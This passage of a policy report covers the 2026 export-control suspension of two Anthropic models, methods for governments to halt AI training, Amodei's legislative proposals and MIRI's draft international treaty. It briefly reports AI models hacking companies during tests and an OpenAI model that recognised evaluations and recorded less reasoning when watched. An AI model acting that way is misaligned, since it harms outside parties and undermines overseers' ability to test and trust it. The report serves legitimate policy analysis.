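The department's best reply is that access may give away part of the technology if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the export rules exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chat with Fable 5 a controlled release.

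The order's geographical reach is another problem, because Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but restricted users from every country. The government could argue that only a blanket rule would work because Anthropic couldn't tell a Russian officer from a Canadian lawyer. That argument holds only if the safeguards were too weak to stop the officer from doing harm, which was the point in dispute.

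Lawyers have disagreed about whether the order as a whole is lawful. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, before the letter was public. A few days later, Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to govern. This is a good argument for controlling the models in some way, but it doesn't show that a user who only receives answers from a model has received an export.

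### Notice, evidence and review

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before the ultimatum that it saw the model as a national security threat.

They also disagree about what happened before the release. Anthropic says that the government explicitly approved it, while one source close to the company says only that officials did not object. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework under which developers could show models to the government before release. No law required a formal decision that either side could later cite as evidence.

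Lutnick's letter did not describe the jailbreak. Anthropic said that the government had offered only verbal evidence by the evening of 12 June, and that the company had to work out which report had prompted the order.

The letter left Anthropic with few formal ways to contest the decision. The company could apply for licences through the bureau's website, but the requirement would last until the bureau issued another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had formally reviewed the order and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's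 job.

Four House members had asked Lutnick more precise questions on 18 June. They included Lieu and Obernolte, who introduced their own bills a month later. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the four asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, and what would persuade him to lift the order. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the statute on emerging technologies. Kessler's answer about the usual practice for "is informed" letters doesn't clearly address that last question.

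Legion LegalTech, a customer and American company with staff in Canada, filed the first legal challenge on 23 June, asking for the order to be struck down. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so there was little left for a judge to block.

### How quickly it worked and what it cost

Anthropic shut off both models less than five hours after the letter arrived and about nine hours after the first demand. The shutdown evidently included copies running in the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because Anthropic had to restore access there separately. So copies held by other companies need not delay a shutdown much if the developer cooperates. Registration checks by customers would have needed hours to take full effect, even with a six-hour expiry, and some use would have continued.

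Reversing the order took much longer than carrying it out. Officials and Anthropic needed two weeks to agree on who could regain access to Mythos 5, although part of that time went into building and testing the new classifier. The order may have slowed the repair, since it barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using Mythos 5 until 26 June and Fable 5 until 30 June. Rozenshtein had warned that those staff might include some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

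Nobody has published a figure for Anthropic's losses from the shutdown. The company warned in its prospectus that such orders could do "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, which averages about $90 million a day, or $1.7 billion over the 19 days of the shutdown. The shutdown probably cost a small fraction of that, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and all the company's other models stayed available. The 47% rise in third-quarter revenue is little help in estimating the loss, since the shutdown fell almost entirely in the second quarter.

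The effect on investors seems to have faded quickly, judging by how far FutureSearch's forecasts recovered once the department lifted the controls. A longer ban might have had a more lasting effect. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote at the time that anything more than a temporary blip would be bad news for American technology firms (Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026)).

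The evidence of harm to customers is mostly anecdotal. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion said every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. A company suing over its losses has reason to describe them as severe, and few others can have come to depend on a model within three days. Customers whose software automatically adopted the newest model were more exposed. The organisations using Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost a security tool for at least two weeks, so the order itself did some harm to security. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more damage.

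### Training, open weights and defiance

Lutnick's letter restricted who could receive two finished models. It did not forbid Anthropic from training a successor, and American staff could keep using both models inside the company. If the danger had come from training or internal use, the order would have done little about it beyond cutting off foreign employees' access.

The shutdown would also have failed if Anthropic had published the weights. The R Street Institute argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is too strong for a hosted model, because the servers are a chokepoint, as the events of 12 June showed. But it is fair for open weights, which anyone can copy. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions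 for this reason.

Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it within hours. It faced criminal penalties, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. A developer with less to lose might have kept its models running and gone to court, where the department would have had to defend its weakest legal argument. A developer outside the United States might have ignored the order.

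The threat affected at least one other American company. On 26 June, OpenAI, which had received no such order, released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners approved by the government. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. One person familiar with the Anthropic order had already described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime", though the regime had no published standard for applicants to meet.

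## How a government could stop a training run

The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 cut off users' access to two Anthropic models but did not stop the company from training the next one. Hadfield's registry has the same limit, because it applies only when a developer puts a model on the market. Some of the harm researchers worry about can happen before then.

Several of the accidents of 2026 would have happened even under a ban on sales. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists three that happened during tests. Anthropic went back through 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed that Gemini had got into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Meta's Muse hacked a company after a mistake in setting up another test gave it access to the internet.

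Theft is another danger before release. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that a spy can steal a model, or the recipe for making it, while the developer is still deciding whether it is safe to sell. A developer can also use an unreleased model to help design its successor. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* found no specific legal constraints on what laboratories may do with the resulting systems. California and New York require only summaries of the risks from internal use.

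### What officials would need to know

To stop a training run, officials need to know where the chips are, who controls them and what they are computing. Chips are the usual starting point because so few companies make and buy them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear export list has between 6 and 59.

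Officials need very little technology to stop a training run by a known American company that obeys the law. They can write the company a letter and send someone to check. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the US government could make American companies slow down today with essentially no further preparation. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much slower pace of development. But in July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow development (quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Both can be right, because the employees had in mind a slowdown across all companies and countries, where each needs proof that the others have slowed down too.

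*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from MIRI, has the fullest inventory of tools and grades each one by how ready it is. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that nobody has even a working prototype. The paper describes the grades as preliminary. They also don't account for legal or political obstacles, so tracking the location and employer of leading AI researchers is graded "high".

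### Counting chips and limiting their production

Manufacturers and distributors can report where they ship each chip, which would show officials who is assembling a large cluster. Barnett and colleagues rate this as high. Tracking fails when a buyer resells or smuggles the chips. It is also harder for chips sold before anyone kept records, so Barnett and colleagues want it to begin soon.

A government can also restrict chip manufacturing. Officials can spot a new plant under construction, and can use satellite images and electricity use to confirm that an existing one has closed (both high feasibility). It is harder to inspect plants to cap the number or type of chips they make, or to control the machines and materials they need (both medium).

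Closing the chip factories would restrict later and larger runs but would not stop any already under way, because existing chips would still work. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts that computing power for AI will reach ten times its 2025 level by 2027 and a hundred times by 2030. If these forecasts are right, a freeze on production in mid-2027 would still prevent about nine-tenths of the computing power expected in 2030. They think a freeze might delay dangerous AI by decades, but only if it starts before the world has built enough chips to create such AI, and nobody knows how many that is.

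### Data centres and cloud companies

Once officials know where large data centres are, they can require the owners to register them, count the chips and compare the total with shipping records. They can also station inspectors or install tamper-resistant cameras. Barnett and colleagues rate both inspection and continuous monitoring as "high". They give a "medium" to moving all AI chips into a few declared sites, which would make counting easier.

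At the site, an operator can switch chips off or limit the speed of the connections between them (high). Limiting the connections is more selective, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, while a model that answers customers' questions needs only a small group of chips working together. In principle, a data centre could keep serving existing models after losing the ability to train a big new one.

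Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can tell how many chips a customer is using, and for how long, without reading the customer's data. Belfield describes a gradually expanding set of duties for data centre owners. Owners would first report large sites, frontier training runs and big jobs for foreign customers. Later, auditors would receive anonymised usage reports and could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Regulators would halt runs that break the rules, and a company that refused oversight would not be allowed to accumulate enough chips to train at the frontier. The American reporting duties that Belfield hoped to extend ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked.

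The puzzles show whether a chip is busy but not what it is doing. A customer could also divide a run among several cloud companies under different names. The shell company experiment suggests this would be easy if nobody checked. A reporting duty on cloud companies therefore needs an office that combines their reports and a rule for identifying the real customer behind each account.

### Controls built into the chips

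Chips could in principle enforce some of the rules themselves. A chip could show roughly where it is by answering a signed message from a nearby server. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time can't be more than 150 kilometres from the server. A chip could also need a permit that expires, like the six-hour registration status described earlier, and stop working if the government didn't renew it.

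Officials could use such chips to monitor sites they can't visit, and an expiring permit would work even if the owner refused to cooperate. But Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of location tracking, usage limits and checks that new chips contain the right mechanism as low. Older chips lack these mechanisms, and an owner who physically holds a chip has plenty of time to look for a way around them. Barnett and colleagues also rate software that monitors what a chip computes as low, and they expect it to be easier to defeat. They rate chips that can run models but not train them efficiently as medium, though these don't help if the danger comes from running a model.

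### Limits on running models and on research

Stopping new training runs does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett and colleagues therefore distinguish between powers over training, post-training and inference. A government that acts later needs more of these powers.

Inference is the hardest to police. A frontier training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, but about 13 chips can run a copy of a trillion-parameter model, so inspectors would have to watch far smaller sites. Limiting or monitoring home computers is rated low. Keeping the weights from spreading is much easier, with a ban on the open release of dangerous models rated high and securing weights against theft rated medium. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and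 disloyal employees. Two years later, Westover still thought foreign states could steal companies' methods.

The last group of measures limits research. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so a limit on chips gets weaker as research advances. Barnett and colleagues suggest banning particular lines of work (medium), monitoring researchers' computers (medium) and having developers train their models to refuse to help with AI research (high). These are the most intrusive measures in the paper and probably the easiest to evade. Ideas are easy to share, and a technique that reduces the computing power needed to run a phone app may also reduce what is needed to train a frontier model. A ban could stop companies from openly pursuing a method, but would struggle to stop a few people from working it out on paper. Barnett and colleagues admit that their measures would greatly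 expand government authority over AI development, but argue that waiting would require even more invasive ones.

### Notice, approval, triggers and waiting periods

Advance notice is the mildest legal measure. A developer tells the government about a large run before it starts, which gives officials time to object but does not itself stop the run. Belfield expects notice to develop into a required risk assessment and then into required approval, as for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. With five to ten companies each starting one or two frontier runs a year, the regulator would decide 5 to 20 applications annually.

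No model exists yet when a developer applies for approval, so the regulator has to judge a forecast. Approval at several stages partly solves this problem, because officials can test the model between pre-training and post-training, and again before the developer uses it internally. But each later stage leaves a more capable model on the developer's servers, where somebody could steal it.

A capability trigger requires a developer to stop or add protections when tests detect an ability named in the law, such as a model copying itself to other machines without help. This targets the danger directly, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading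 it. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers said they could not tell whether it was safe.

Lifland and colleagues prefer to start with rules that don't depend on such judgements:

- A temporary pause in improving models, which officials could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their computing on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of computing, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company has to publish. That would leave 5% for everything else, including secret work on more capable models.
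- A rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
- A limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors.

They regard the last as the best in theory and the hardest to do well. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month, which is less strict than it sounds because a company at that limit all year would run a risk of about 11%. Nobody can currently measure the difference between a 1% risk and a 3% risk.

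Two bills in Congress could halt AI development. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend development applies only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place.

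### Amodei's November 2026 proposals

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", which combines several of these forms. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) between them set out its five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
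2. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, internal use or training that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined procedure.
3. Every frontier company would admit outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
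5. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures that go with them, and would block training or deployment of models that crossed a threshold without the measures.

The fifth principle's power is much broader than the FRONTIER Act's, because officials could use it before any danger was imminent. Amodei suggests giving it to CAISI, the federal testing centre. Third Way considered CAISI's budget too small even for testing. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

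Lifland supports the first three principles and the power to block, but would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than rely on thresholds and safety measures. Westover explains that relying on them is risky because nobody currently knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors would have to use their own judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and companies might then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Westover also compares waiting until a model is dangerous to braking only at the edge of a cliff.

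This is a serious criticism of the fifth principle, but a cap on computing limits harmless research as well as dangerous research, so the government would be under constant pressure to raise it.

Others doubt that companies would comply in good faith. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, expects risk reports to be easy for developers to game and says evaluators already inside the companies have not received the full access they were promised. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, said Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, which did none of what Amodei's essay describes. According to the article, that bill would have restricted the government's power to block models to cases of imminent catastrophic harm.

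The scope of the rules is also disputed. A critic quoted by Hot Air says that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1% of what the leading models now use. That much computing costs about $17 million at the prices assumed earlier. The threshold would be defensible for a duty to notify, which is what the EU uses it for. But it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's assurance that the rules would fall entirely or mostly on frontier companies, particularly if the rules include a power to block training.

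### What the waits and the delay would achieve

Anthropic has already adopted milder versions of two of these measures. It moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, in an account reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

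Lifland estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
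|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay's length, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is this small because only one run is late. Anthropic's researchers keep experimenting, with help from the models they already have, and the chips set aside for the run can do other work in the meantime.

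The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model, so the delays add up. But during each wait, researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, a 60-day wait for each new model provides about four extra months.

The two sets of estimates come from the same model, which has wide margins of error, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland's figures for the 60 to 90 days also assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so the real effect could well be smaller. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

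A delay can still be useful if the company uses the time to protect its weights, a benefit the forecasts don't measure. But outsiders can't verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait. The delay is probably real, though, because the company had already mentioned one of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. A legal duty to notify the government of planned runs would have put the original date on record.

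Competition also limits what a company will do by itself. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI paused its largest run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. But a company that pauses for longer may lose customers, investors and staff. OpenAI's rules also let it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

### Better algorithms

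Belfield acknowledges that controlling AI through chips would be much less attractive if algorithms improved a great deal or if developers learned to train across scattered machines. Both have happened to some extent.

Suppose a government limits new training runs to a tenth of the compute used for today's largest. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, developers catch up with today's models in about 27 months, or about 13 if it halves every four months.

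The faster rate is no longer far-fetched. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, add that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers all kinds of progress, so it doesn't show that algorithms alone are improving twice as fast. A strict limit would also slow the research, because both the experiments and the AI systems that help run them need chips. This is a good reason to limit all the computing a company uses for research, not only its largest training run.

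A law that counted only pre-training would also miss improvements from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) attributes much of 2025's progress to using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to about 25% between January and October that year, largely without bigger training runs.

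According to Zvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Perplexity improves whether the developer used more chips or better methods, so it would help a regulator notice gains that counting FLOP would miss. But it too leaves out whatever the model learns later from reinforcement learning.

### Training spread over many sites

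Training normally happens in one place because the chips have to share their results after every step. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustments from one step take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and sending them over a connection of one gigabit a second takes nearly two hours. Newer methods let each site take a hundred or more steps before it shares anything, which makes ordinary internet connections usable.

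The public demonstrations are small so far. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. By the usual formula, training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold. In May 2025, its successor, INTELLECT-2, used reinforcement learning across scattered machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model.

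Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many sites than pre-training. Most of the work is the model attempting problems, which each site can do alone, sending back only the text of its attempts. Each site also needs a fresh copy of the weights from time to time, which for a 400-billion-parameter model again takes nearly two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. A group that already had good open weights could therefore do useful post-training on machines that inspectors wouldn't think to visit.

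Large companies also split training runs across sites, but their sites are easy to find. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked large data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could train models together. The risk with such companies is badly drafted rules. Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second in a single data centre. A site with 40,000 chips, each with a theoretical maximum of 10¹⁵ operations a second, falls below that threshold. Yet five such sites working together at the speed assumed earlier would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. An honest developer would still have had to report the run under the order's rule on models, but officials looking for a hidden run would have had no record of the sites.

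The remedy is to count all the chips a company owns or rents, wherever they are. This would cover every developer now at the frontier but do little about small groups improving open models. Preventing the publication of dangerous weights would work better against those groups.

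## An international agreement to halt frontier AI development

If the United States capped the computing its companies could use in training runs, Chinese companies could carry on. MIRI therefore argues that the limits have to be international, and its researchers have written a draft treaty with specific numbers.

### The Off Switch, the Halt and the alternatives

MIRI uses "Off Switch" to mean the capacity to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, and "Halt" to mean the lasting use of that capacity. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian members of parliament that an off switch would not mean shutting down all AI development. In MIRI's account, governments might begin with a short pause, perhaps after a "warning shot" AI disaster, and use the time to negotiate a long moratorium. Specialised systems for biology or medicine could continue throughout.

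Barnett and Scher compare this path with three others:

- In a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence first and uses it to control AI development everywhere.
- Under light-touch regulation, governments leave most decisions to the companies. MIRI thought this was roughly the situation in April 2026.
- Under a threat of sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to attack rival AI projects, for example with cyberattacks.

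They rate each path on four dangers. "Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with a harmful regime or set of values.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

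MIRI prefers an international halt mainly because of the risk of losing control of AI. A national project would still race to build systems that nobody knows how to control, and MIRI thinks even the winner would lose power to its own machines. Light-touch regulation has the same problem, and would probably also let companies publish powerful models that help people make biological weapons. Sabotage works only if countries can monitor each other's projects, so security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies.

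The ratings are judgements that depend heavily on how likely one thinks loss of control is. Someone who expects companies to solve that problem would have much less reason to accept the drawbacks of a halt. The "low" rating for war also seems too optimistic, because MIRI's draft treaty allows members to attack the data centres of countries that break the rules.

### Who would run the agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft such an agreement, using principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI wrote a much more detailed draft, with fifteen articles and a commentary. They describe its numbers as best guesses.

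Article I commits members not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone in their territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

Article III creates a technical body to run the system day to day and an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director can tighten a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Either country could therefore block a tightening that the other considered urgent.

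### Limits on chips and training

Article IV sets the limits on training. It treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site; approved methods only |
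| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are far stricter than the thresholds for registration. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses 1% of the compute that brings a developer under New York's law, and costs about $1.7 million at the prices assumed earlier. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests.

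Article V covers any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to bring all such clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, any serial numbers, and how the chips connect. The country would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction.

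Under Article VI, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and the council could cap yearly chip production. Article VII provides for continuous checks on how owners use the chips, using inspectors, cameras and power measurements. If the inspectors can't tell what a cluster is doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

### How the limits fit together

At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator would do better by using less precise arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast, and by getting half the theoretical maximum out of each chip. Each chip would then perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed, 16 chips perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and reach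 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

The table applies the same speed to clusters of other sizes. The last column comes from a phased timetable in the draft's appendix, which gives the smallest clusters much longer than the 120 days in Article V.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
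| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | Never |

Clusters of every size except the largest go on the register shortly before they could finish a banned training run. The largest are the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure whether they could locate one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

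The low limits leave time to find a hidden site before it far exceeds them. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would pass the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶.

The register is less suited to enforcing the limit on post-training. Sixteen chips that don't have to be registered could reach the banned 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks, so a group could illegally improve a downloaded model without owning a monitored cluster. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so the group could fully retrain a model of up to about 80 billion parameters. It could work on larger models by using methods that adjust only a small part of the model.

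### Restrictions on research

The numbers stay useful only if training methods stop improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to watch clusters as small as about five chips after one year and about two chips after two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

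Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, allow training outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited part of this research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, keep track of their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. But they also estimate that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. They call research bans "normally a bad idea" and defend this one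 only as unavoidable.

### Inspections, violations and withdrawal

Article X relies heavily on national intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. A member can also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The host country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

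But the council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own territory. Scher and colleagues model this article on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it.

Article XI gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Here too, either power could block a finding against itself.

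Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may act without the council's approval. Outside emergencies, it should first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, it may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The member must say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

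This combination is dangerous in a dispute between the two main members. Either could veto an inspection that might have cleared up a misunderstanding, but could not veto an attack. Barring countries from voting on inspections of their own territory would help, though both governments might then refuse to sign.

The technical body can test models trained under the agreement and propose new limits (Article XIII). The council can amend the text for all members (Article XIV). A country may leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year it must give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and it remains open to attack if it later tries to build superintelligence (Article XV).

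### Halting alone

A common objection to a halt is that it would hand the lead to whoever continues. Scher and colleagues agree that this would happen if only one country stopped. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted without enforcement elsewhere, another developer might reach the frontier in a couple of years.

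President Trump believes the American lead is longer, at least a year and perhaps two. In September 2026 he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Even a two-year lead wouldn't protect a country that halted development alone for decades.

The objection is weaker against an agreement under which both countries stop together, but the country that is ahead would still lose its lead. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up the American lead, but they think a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts, should be reason enough. Trump has called the danger a hoax, so giving up the lead to avoid it would make no sense to him.

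China's government doesn't want a halt either. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned that "fear-mongering" would disrupt global governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). The next day Guo said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, with the United Nations as the main channel (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). The state-backed *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance, as Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" (Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls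 to Slow Frontier Research* (2026)).

MIRI's draft would address the complaint about exclusion, because China would have the same veto as the United States. But the draft's two-member council would not be the UN-led system that China says it wants.

### Reasons to join and reasons to cheat

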